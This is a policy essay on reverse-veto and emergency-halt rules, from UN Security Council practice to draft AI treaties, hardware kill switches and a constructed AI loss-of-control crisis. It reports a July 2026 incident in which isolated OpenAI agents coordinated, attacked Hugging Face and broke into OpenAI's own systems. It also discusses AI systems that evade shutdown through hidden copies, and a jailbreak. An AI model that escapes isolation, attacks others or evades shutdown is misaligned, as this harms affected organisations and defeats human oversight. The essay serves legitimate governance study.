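World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024 without giving the UN Secretary-General the authority he wanted. The pact asked him to consult governments and consider how the UN could respond better to global shocks within its existing powers. He could already call a meeting, so the main thing he did not get was governments' advance agreement that one would happen. Their reluctance to accept even automatic meetings is discouraging for anyone who wants an automatic response with legal force.

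The Council has accepted more limits on the veto when it knew whom the measure would affect. Chesterman describes a June 1993 resolution on Haiti, where soldiers had overthrown the elected president. It set a date for sanctions to start unless the Secretary-General reported that they were unnecessary. If the Council later suspended them, they could return once he reported that the coup leaders were breaking their promises. The sanctions began that month, stopped in August and returned in October. This was close to a reverse veto, except that an official's report, rather than a vote, could prevent the sanctions.

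Axel Marschik, an Austrian diplomat, would extend this approach to any country found to have committed a gross violation of the Charter. The country would automatically lose financial aid and eligibility for UN posts, and might face limits on flights or internet access. Chesterman doubts that Council members will agree to many such provisions after the quarrel over the Iran snapback. Marschik's idea also depends on who makes the finding, because a permanent member could veto a finding by the Council and so prevent the penalties.

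### The case for the veto

The best defence of the veto is that it keeps the great powers in the UN and prevents the others from using the organisation to fight one of them. In 1945 the great powers made clear that there would be no UN without the veto. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, never included the United States, and Germany, Japan and Italy left it in the 1930s.

A Council decision to use force means little without countries willing and able to carry it out. If the Council had had no veto and had voted in March 2022 to drive Russia out of Ukraine by force, other countries would have had to either fight a nuclear power or openly ignore the Council's order. Russia makes a version of this argument, and Peters concedes that it has merit.

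Cai Congyan, a Chinese legal scholar whose work Chesterman reviews, adds that small countries have good reason to fear what great powers might do through the Council, so inaction can be the lesser evil. This argument applies more strongly to a reverse veto like the Iran snapback, because a single great power could use it against a small country.

Critics reply that the veto covers much more than decisions about war. Permanent members have used it against aid deliveries, a panel of experts and the referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court, none of which would have forced anyone to fight a great power. They have also used it to protect their friends, which has little to do with keeping the great powers in the organisation. Under the Charter, countries involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but Chesterman notes that permanent members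 have voted anyway and have even vetoed such resolutions.

Membership of the UN Security Council has not always restrained the great powers. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003, both without the Council's approval.

The defence of the veto is strong for military force and for severe sanctions on a great power, but much weaker for fact-finding. Even in 1946, the Soviet Union accepted majority rule for inspections while refusing it for punishment. The Chemical Weapons Convention draws a similar line, since inspections are not subject to the veto but the gravest cases go to the UN, where the veto still applies. A reverse veto that sends inspectors or briefly pauses an activity is therefore easier to defend than one that punishes.

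### Where the permanent members stand

France still supports suspending the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Peters reports that France hesitated before sponsoring the 2022 debate rule because it hoped to persuade all five permanent members to accept its own proposal and feared the debates would divide them. The United Kingdom is committed to the code of conduct.

The United States has supported permanent seats for Japan, Germany and India at various times, but Chesterman observes that it has never backed a formal plan to enlarge the Council. In 2024 it also endorsed two permanent seats for Africa, without the veto. The Biden administration promised restraint in using the veto, but the Trump administration continued to veto resolutions on Gaza in 2025.

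China warned in 2022 that the new debates could cause "procedural confusion and inconsistency", and in October 2026 it told the Assembly that its latest veto upheld "a correct sense of right and wrong". Russia regards the veto as essential to the Council's work. Izvestia reports that Russia wants more seats for Asia and Africa but no more for the West.

The Pact for the Future committed governments to intensify their talks on the veto, including on limiting its scope and use, but set no deadline. Izvestia reported in September 2026 that negotiators hoped for first agreements on Council reform by the end of the year, and that limits on the veto were among the most disputed points.

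## Emergency powers and vetoes in draft AI agreements

Some draft AI agreements have rules that resemble a reverse veto, although no published AI proposal appears to use that name. Under these rules, an official can restrict AI training before governments have voted, or AI chips stop working unless governments agree to keep them running. All of the drafts come from researchers, and no government has adopted any of them.

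The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much computation.

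The ban is part of the agreement, so it stays in force even if the governments later disagree. The governments' voting rules matter more when a limit turns out to be too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today, so someone has to be able to lower the limit.

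### Thirty days without a vote

An Executive Council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus, so either government could block a proposal. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips and monitor training, and either government could veto its decisions. The Council could admit other countries, each with the same veto, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the Council may never grow beyond the first two.

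If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval.

Suppose that on 1 March, when the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, researchers find a training method that makes runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP dangerous. Such runs are legal with approval. The Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³ that day, which makes them illegal immediately. When the thirty days end on 31 March, the United States wants to keep the lower limit but China does not, so the limit returns to 10²⁴ without China having to win a vote or give a reason.

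The restriction therefore takes effect by default for a month, then lapses by default because one member can end it. Under the Iran snapback, by contrast, nothing changed for thirty days, and then sanctions took effect with no end date.

An emergency change may not last even the thirty days that the emergency clause allows, because another clause lets either government veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", and MIRI describes the emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days". If the general veto applies from the start, China could restore the old limit on the afternoon of 1 March. The power would then amount to a silence procedure, in which one objection is enough to block a decision. Adding a sentence to the draft that suspends the veto for thirty days would settle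 the question.

The power also depends on someone holding the post. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for four years, so either government could keep the job vacant by blocking appointments, as the United States did with seats on the World Trade Organization's appeals tribunal.

A government that wants more caution can also block new runs one at a time. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site before it starts. If China lets the lower limit lapse, the United States can still refuse new runs, but this power does not extend to runs that both inspectors have already approved.

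The technical body can pause those runs if it notices worrying abilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until the body considers the run safe. But either government can veto this order too, so the United States could cancel a pause that affected an American company. Under a reverse veto, the pause would stand unless both governments voted to lift it. Neither could then shield its own companies, and neither could pause a rival's run without first convincing the technical body.

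Scher and colleagues defend unanimity, arguing that it reflects the two countries' actual power over AI and protects against short-term pressure to relax the rules. Unanimity does protect the limits already in the text, but it makes any new limit harder to keep.

### The earlier draft with fifteen members

Two months earlier, a different version appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article III of that treaty, the Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by a conference of all the parties. No member has a veto.

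The Director-General has the same thirty-day power, but the members then have 24 hours to reach consensus on keeping the change. If they fail, they vote, and the change survives only if a majority of those "present and voting" support it, so a tie ends it. A majority is eight votes if all fifteen members vote. UN practice doesn't count members that abstain as voting, so five votes to four would be enough if six abstained.

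In the example above, China would need seven allies to restore the old limit if everyone voted. Supporters of the lower limit still have to win the vote, so this is not a full reverse veto. It would be one if the lower limit stayed unless a majority of all fifteen members voted to remove it. If all fifteen vote yes or no, the two rules give the same result, since one side must have at least eight votes. The default matters when members abstain or are absent, and it matters much more when removing the limit requires a supermajority.

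The agency in this draft can also pause a training run. The Council oversees the agency and decides most matters by majority, so a majority could presumably lift a pause, though no clause states this. If so, the pause is a reverse veto, because it starts without a vote and continues until the agency or a majority of the Council ends it. No single country could cancel it or keep it in place.

The earlier draft made it easier to start a run. Under *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty, a developer has approval if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can give notice that it needs more time as often as it likes, so this rule helps a developer only when the agency fails to reply at all. MIRI's November draft instead requires written approval from both inspectors. The move from fifteen members to two therefore made it harder to start a run, but also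 made it easier to end a new restriction.

### Attacks that need no vote

Both drafts let one state use force without asking the Council. Under Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, which MIRI kept almost unchanged, a state can take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. It can hack the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. The state should try sanctions first, except in an emergency. It has to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate if its response is measured.

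The Council reviews the action afterwards. In the fifteen-member version, a majority can find that it was unnecessary or disproportionate and take measures against the state responsible. In the two-member version, both states must agree to such a finding. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, China would call the attack unjustified, the United States would disagree, and the Council would reach no finding. The attack would then stand by default, much as a trade ruling stands if the winner opposes rejecting it. Unlike in a trade dispute, however, no independent panel would have examined the evidence.

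Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets the text limit the use of force. This is reasonable, but it leaves a government alarmed by a foreign training run with few quick options short of an attack. It can complain, and the other side has five days to explain itself. It can request an inspection, but in the two-member version the accused government can veto it. A pause that only both governments together could lift would give the alarmed government a safer choice.

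### Pauses ordered by safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a computing threshold and examine models above it at intervals during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states "should ensure its development is paused".

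The proposal has no rules for how the institutes would vote, how long a pause would last or who could lift it. States remain responsible for enforcement, so the government of the developer's country could in practice overrule a pause by not enforcing it. That government might also influence the finding. Scholefield and colleagues note that only a developer's home institute may have the access and security clearance for the most sensitive tests. The other institutes would then have to accept the home institute's results.

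The wording is also unclear about whether a model can proceed while the institutes are undecided. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that it has to wait. But states have to pause a model only once the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it can continue until then. The British institute has acknowledged that tests cannot yet establish that a model is safe, so the treaty could stop nearly every model above the threshold if developers had to prove safety. If the institutes had to prove danger instead, a pause might come too late.

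### Chips that need permission to keep running

These drafts mostly rely on people to obey an order. In *Part III* of a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a more ambitious idea, which is to build the voting rule into the chips. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This processor would enforce rules about what the chip may compute, and the rules would have an expiry date. Several major governments would each hold a secret digital key and use it to sign a renewal before the rules expired. The processor would check the signatures, and if too few arrived in time, the chip would lock.

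In the basic version, all keyholders have to sign any change to the rules, and the new rules then last perhaps three months. If they cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

In reverse-veto terms, the halt is the measure that takes effect automatically at the deadline unless enough keyholders sign.

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan hold the keys to the chips in every large training centre, and the current permission runs out on 30 June. The European Union thinks an American training run is dangerous and refuses to sign the renewal, but the other four sign. If renewal takes all five signatures, the chips stop at the end of 30 June. That also stops the European Union's own training, which gives it a reason not to refuse lightly. If renewal takes three signatures, the chips keep running unless the European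 Union persuades two other keyholders to refuse as well.

In general, if there are n keyholders and renewal takes k signatures, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop the chips.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | What one keyholder can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Five | One | Stop the chips |
| Three | Three | Neither stop the chips nor keep them running |
| One | Five | Keep the chips running |

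Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule for licences that apply to particular users. A user's chips could then be disabled only if every major state refused to sign the licence.

A missing signature has the same effect as a refusal. Suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance of missing a deadline because of a technical fault or a crisis at home, and these failures are independent. If all five must sign, renewal fails by accident about 5% of the time, and four renewals a year carry about an 18% chance of at least one accidental shutdown. If only three of the five had to sign, renewal would fail by accident about once in 100,000 attempts.

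The fixed deadline is a drawback in an emergency, because a keyholder that becomes alarmed on 5 April cannot stop the chips until 30 June. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first permissions might last only a month, so that governments can fix software faults quickly. They also suggest that later permissions may need to be short if AI develops very fast. Keyholders could stop a dangerous run within days only if permissions lasted days, and each renewal would bring another risk of an accidental shutdown.

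### What happens when a keyholder refuses

Aarne and Petrie warn that a keyholder could refuse to sign until it got what it wanted. The worst case is a government that has secretly broken the locks on its own chips, because its refusal could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Requiring fewer signatures reduces this danger but creates another. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but the government might claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a secure device that will not sign two conflicting renewals.

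They also consider accepting the veto, which would mean that every major government had to consent to further AI development. One could justify this requirement on the grounds that the whole world bears the risk. The veto would be easier to accept if governments could separate research chips from those that run existing services, so that a refusal did not shut down critical systems.

Major states might not accept a system in which the others could outvote them. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block new rules, because the others might join together to slow down the chips it uses or force it to share its technology.

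A fallback ruleset could make a refusal less drastic. An expired chip would return to a permanent set of basic rules instead of locking. It could still handle small tasks, and perhaps run models that governments had already approved, but it could not train the most advanced ones. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights. The fallback would be technically difficult to build into early versions, and they expect that major states would still find it "unacceptable" to lose advanced AI research indefinitely. Since that objection is to an indefinite loss, a refusal that lapsed after a month unless more keyholders joined it might be easier to accept.

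Aarne and Petrie also calculate when a state would gain by cheating. Staying in the agreement has a value of 1, and winning an AI race has a value of W. If the state cheats first, the race ends in a catastrophe with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the state wins with probability p. It gains by cheating only if W × (1 − d) × p is greater than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, p has to be more than about 74%. If winning is worth 2 and the risk is the same, p has to be more than about 56%. In this model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, so the model probably understates the temptation to cheat.

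Locks on chips can increase p, because a state that breaks its own locks leaves its rivals' locks in place. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if it used the hardware only to verify what chips were doing.

### Whether the hardware exists

Scher and colleagues leave expiring permissions out of their draft but mention them as a way to discourage countries from withdrawing. New chips could need continuing approval from several countries to keep running, or the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Unlike a kill switch, which works only if someone can send the signal, an expired permission stops the chips even if communications fail.

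In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes chip licences and built-in caps on computation. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress and thought the full two to five years still lay ahead, which would mean the controls are ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Adding them to existing chips could take another one to two years, even if governments already knew where the chips were.

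A government that wanted expiring permissions in 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on people. MIRI's agreement would put inspectors in data centres, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify. An inspector's written permission could expire just as a digital one would, but the host country could ignore the expiry and leave the chips running.

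### The rules side by side

| Draft and measure | Trigger | Clock | Stop vote | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: emergency change to a limit | Director-General sees a security risk | 30 days | Refusal by the United States or China | Applies at once, then lapses |
| Scher and colleagues: pause order | Technical body sees worrying behaviour | None | Veto by the United States or China | Pause continues until the technical body lifts it |
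| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: emergency change to a limit | Director-General sees a security risk | 30 days, with 24 hours to seek consensus | None needed, since keeping the change takes a majority of those voting | Applies at once, then lapses |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: pause order | Agency sees worrying behaviour | None | Presumably a majority of the Council | Pause continues until the agency lifts it |
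| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: protective action (similar in the later draft) | One state has credible evidence | None | None beforehand, only a later review | Action goes ahead |
| Scholefield and colleagues: pause | Institutes find an unacceptable risk | None | None, but the developer's government can fail to enforce it | Unclear while the institutes are undecided |
| Aarne and Petrie: expiring chip permission, with five keyholders | The expiry date | Three months, for example | Five signatures or three, depending on the rule | Chips lock or return to basic rules |

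## An AI emergency under a reverse veto, step by step

The emergency described here is a constructed example. No government has agreed to rules like these, and the events, times and votes are fictional.

Suppose China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed an agreement on AI emergencies. They sit on a council where no member has a veto, supported by a technical office with its own inspectors. Any of the five governments, or the head of the office, can raise an alarm by filing evidence that an AI system is acting outside its developer's control. An interim halt begins six hours later unless four of the five governments vote against it. Any four can also vote to end the halt after it has begun. Otherwise it ends after fourteen days unless three governments vote to renew it.

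Six hours is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for stopping an inspection. The Iran snapback took 30 days after a state complained to the Security Council, or about 65 if that state first went through the nuclear agreement's own dispute procedure.

One morning a French hospital group finds AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, inside its computers. French investigators trace them to a model that an American company runs in data centres in Texas. Several electricity companies use the same model to balance supply and demand. The investigators see no sign that a person is directing the agents, and France files an alarm.

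| Time | What happens | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | France sends its evidence to the technical office. | An agreed standard and a secure way to send secrets |
| Hour 2 | The office accepts the filing and tells the United States and the company. | Experts on call day and night |
| Hour 6 | Nobody has won a stop vote, so the interim halt begins. | An American law that obliges the company to obey, and a tested off switch |
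| Hour 30 | Inspectors reach the data centres. | Visas, security clearances and analysis tools |
| Day 5 | The inspectors report their first findings. | Complete records of what the agents did |
| Day 14 | The halt ends unless three governments renew it. | A plan for restarting the system safely |

### Filing the evidence

France has to show more than a break-in, because ordinary criminals could be using the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a definition under which control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition works for planning but makes a poor trigger, because France can't know at hour 0 how hard it will be to regain control.

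A lower standard would suit a temporary halt better. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that governments should respond as soon as a developer loses control, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there may be little time to intervene. They would treat the theft of a model, or AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the same way. The underlying paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), sorts incidents by whether they need international coordination, only an alert, or no international response. If France's evidence were thin, the technical office could issue an alert and ask France for more, without starting the clock.

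China might accept loss of control as a category. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, added the prevention of loss of control to its AI safety principles in 2025.

But no one government or company has all the evidence. France can show that the agents broke into a hospital, but only the company's records can show whether an employee told them to. Gomez and Machado warn of the reverse case, in which a developer notices the first sign of trouble but cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere. France may have traced the agents with intelligence methods it wants to keep secret, and the company will regard its records as trade secrets. China has a similar objection to outside checks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House,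 that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

The office could review the secret material and tell the council only whether the filing meets the standard. France would need to show credible signs of lost control rather than proof, and the company would have six hours to show that people were in charge. If the office demanded proof before any halt, the company could prevent a halt by withholding its records.

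Governments that have not agreed on a standard may lose hours deciding whether they have an emergency. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated crisis with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge the model, so they had to rely on its developer's account.

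### Switching the system off

At hour 6 the agreement obliges the United States to make the company stop the model. The council has no police, so the United States could refuse. The other four governments could then shut down any copies on their own territory and block traffic from the Texas data centres, but they could not switch off the computers there. Expiring chip permissions might do that one day, though the hardware isn't ready. The reverse veto would still matter, because the United States would have to openly break a promise to keep the model running, whereas under an ordinary voting rule it could vote against the halt.

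Copies are a problem even if the United States cooperates. The company may have backups in another country, and the agents may have made copies of their own. Gruetzemacher warns that a system resisting control could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart after the emergency seems over. A halt therefore requires a list, made beforehand, of every place the company keeps the model. A halt is also easier if nobody has stolen the model, which is one reason Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want governments to improve the protection of model weights.

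If the company had published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, and an order to one company would not stop them. In the second half of the exercise by Shamir and colleagues, a rival model appeared that was equally capable, had few safeguards and could be freely downloaded. The governments then lost the leverage they had over the first developer.

The electricity companies also need to keep supplying power. The agreement could exempt them, but then the dangerous model would keep running inside the power grid. It would be safer to require every essential service to keep an older model or a manual procedure ready and to practise switching to it. Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. Their willingness matters less when the halt is automatic, but governments that fear a blackout could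 still vote to stop the halt.

### What the inspectors can find out

The inspectors reach Texas a day after the halt begins. They need to find out whether the agents have stopped, whether any copies remain and whether anyone was directing them. The company can protect unrelated secrets, as a chemical factory can under managed access, but it has to show the inspectors the agents' records.

Real investigations suggest that five days is enough for only part of this. In July 2026, agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, and they started work on its premises nine days after it had traced the break-in to its agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the team spent six days there over three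 visits and received a fuller set of records only on the last visit. The team had about 1,300 long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The report came out on 26 August.

Inspectors would need their own AI tools too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to a downloadable Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. The technical office should choose and test a downloadable model before it has to send inspectors to Texas.

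### Missed emergencies and false alarms

On day 3 the United States calls a stop vote. Russia and the United Kingdom vote with the United States, France votes against, and China abstains. The stop vote gets three of the four votes it needs, so the halt continues.

A "supporter" here is any government that doesn't vote to stop the halt, including one that abstains. Suppose each of the five governments supports a halt with probability 0.7 in a real emergency and 0.1 in a false alarm, and that each decides independently. If a halt needs all five supporters, the chance of a halt in a real emergency is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it needs only one, it fails only when all five governments oppose it. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the halt goes ahead about 99.8% of the time.

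For the rules in between, if each government has a chance p of supporting the halt and k supporters are needed, the chance of a halt is the sum of C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ for every j from k to 5. Here C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j governments out of five.

| Supporters needed | Votes that stop the halt | Chance of a halt in a real emergency | Chance of a halt in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
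| Five | One | 17% | 0.001% |
| Four | Two | 53% | 0.05% |
| Three | Three | 84% | 0.9% |
| Two | Four | 97% | 8% |
| One | Five | 99.8% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ten in every hundred alarms are real, a rule that needs three supporters misses 1.6 of the ten on average and causes about one needless halt. With two supporters, it misses 0.3 and causes about seven needless halts. With one, it misses almost none but causes about 37.

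Requiring two supporters instead of three therefore catches 1.3 more emergencies but adds 6.6 needless halts. That is worthwhile if missing an emergency is at least five times as bad as a needless halt. Requiring only one supporter catches just 0.28 more emergencies and adds another 29.5 needless halts, so a missed emergency would have to be about a hundred times as bad. Some people who worry about human extinction would accept that tradeoff. But the calculation leaves out that governments would probably start ignoring halts after 37 needless ones. Two supporters, the rule in the constructed agreement, looks like a reasonable compromise for a two-week halt.

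The figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five vote independently, which is unrealistic for great powers. In the Security Council's votes on Iran in September 2025 and September 2026, China and Russia voted together every time, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted together on the other side. If the five always voted in those two blocs, there would be only two independent votes.

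| Supporters needed | Real emergency, two blocs | False alarm, two blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 49% | 1% |
| Three | 70% | 10% |
| One or two | 91% | 19% |

Requiring two supporters is no safer than requiring one when members are split into two blocs, because each bloc has at least two members. Requiring three leaves the decision to the Western bloc alone.

Governments may also vote alike because they have all seen the same evidence. If four of them rely on one French intelligence report and the report is wrong, their agreement adds very little. Votes will depend, too, on which country's company built the system. The United States has reasons to protect an American company even in a real emergency, and a rival may support a halt for its own advantage. Suppose China supports halting an American system with probability 0.6 in a false alarm, while the other four governments stay at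 0.1 and all five vote independently. The chance of a needless halt rises from 41% to 74% if one supporter is enough, and from 8% to 23% if two are needed.

The technical office's check on the evidence partly protects against this. It would work best if the office's experts came from several countries and had their own data, so that they did not just repeat the complaining government's account.

### When the halt runs out

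The fourteen-day limit avoids a veto on termination, but it could also let a dangerous system restart because the council is deadlocked.

Gruetzemacher's framework distinguishes accidental losses of control from those in which a system works against the people trying to control it. An accident, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, calls for something like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which stops trading automatically and resets quickly. When a system is resisting control, Gruetzemacher would keep the restrictions until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them earlier would bring back the original danger. A halt that expires automatically therefore suits accidents but is risky against a system that resists.

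The default could depend on what the inspectors find. If they report that the system is under control, the halt would lapse on day 14. If they report that it is still resisting, or that they cannot account for every copy, the halt would continue for another fourteen days unless four governments voted to stop it. This rule would also give the host a reason to cooperate. With a simple expiry date, the United States could get the system back by delaying the inspectors for two weeks, but under this rule delay would prolong the halt.

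### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 show how fast an alarm would need to be. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from METR, Hugging Face, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

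| Date in July | What happened | Could a government have filed an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The agents began to organise. | No, because nobody outside OpenAI could have known. |
| 11 to 13 | The attack peaked. | No, because Hugging Face was only starting to find out. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in but did not know which model was responsible. | Yes, but it could not have named the system. |
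| 19 | An OpenAI security alert went off, and the company began stopping the evaluation runs. | Only if OpenAI had shared the alert |
| 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. | Yes, if OpenAI had reported it at once |
| 21 | OpenAI made its responsibility public. | Yes |

If OpenAI had told the technical office on 20 July, the halt would have started that night or early on the 21st under a six-hour clock. By then, a week had passed since the attack's peak, and OpenAI was already stopping the runs. Even an immediate halt would have come too late. Most of the delay came from noticing the attack and finding out whose agents were behind it, and no voting rule would speed up either step.

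On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were the attackers. Under a duty to search, Hugging Face could have reported an attack by unknown AI agents as soon as it noticed one, and every large developer would then have had a day to check whether its systems were involved. OpenAI might have found the connection several days earlier, which would have mattered because the agents spent 13 to 19 July breaking further into OpenAI's own research computers. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant.

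Whether a government could have raised an alarm in this case also depends on the standard. OpenAI stopped the runs itself once it understood what was happening, so control was probably not lost in Gruetzemacher's sense. Under that definition, a government would have had no grounds for an alarm, even though hundreds of agents were attacking another company without their developer's knowledge. Gomez and Machado's trigger is loss of control by the developer, which would have covered this case.

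### The American order of June 2026

A month earlier, another American developer had disabled two models within hours of a US government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an export control order barring foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune shortly after midnight that access was off. Six hours is therefore about the right time to allow a cooperative company to disable a model.

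The order was much weaker on evidence. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

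A senior official instead emphasized the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, which the official said had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but other researchers can repeat its comparison with other models. On that evidence, the order looks like a false alarm, or at least an excessive response to a minor weakness.

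The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June, when a fourteen-day halt would have expired, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Bove, 2026; Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Users could turn to Anthropic's older models throughout, and the electricity companies in the constructed example would need a similar fallback.

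Under the hypothetical agreement, the technical office would have rejected an alarm based on this evidence, since a jailbreak does not mean that a system has escaped its developer's control. But the United States could still have issued the order under its own law. A government doesn't need a reverse veto to halt a model on its own territory, so the rule matters when the host government is reluctant, as the United States is in the example.

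Muhammad Amir is more pessimistic in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He argues that governments can borrow red lines and crisis channels from nuclear arms control but not its means of enforcement, because the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. His example is the June order, which halted one model even though rival systems already had the weakness that worried the government. This is a strong objection to halting a model to prevent misuse, since users can switch to another. It is weaker when a particular system is out of control. Stopping the agents in the French hospital would still be useful even if a rival company had an equally capable model.

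### Agreements written before the crisis

Nearly everything in the hypothetical example has to exist before the alarm. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will build much of it in normal times, because the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation. They expect a crisis to change this by shortening the time for decisions and weakening vetoes, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis did for banking rules. They do not want a crisis, but think governments should have treaties drafted in case one comes.

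One example of drafting an agreement in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough governments would support it, so the final agreement came relatively quickly. Chatham House recommends fixing the main obligations of an AI agreement in advance and making the rest modular, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. Governments could work on a draft without committing to adopt it, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later.

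This might make a reverse veto easier to negotiate, but the six-hour clock can't start while the treaty is only a draft. Negotiators could take a few more years over refrigerant gases because the gases do their damage over decades, but the attack on Hugging Face went from its first messages to its peak in three days. If the five governments had only a draft when the agents entered the French hospital, they would still have to sign it, and the emergency might be over before they did. An off-the-shelf treaty would therefore mostly help with the next emergency.

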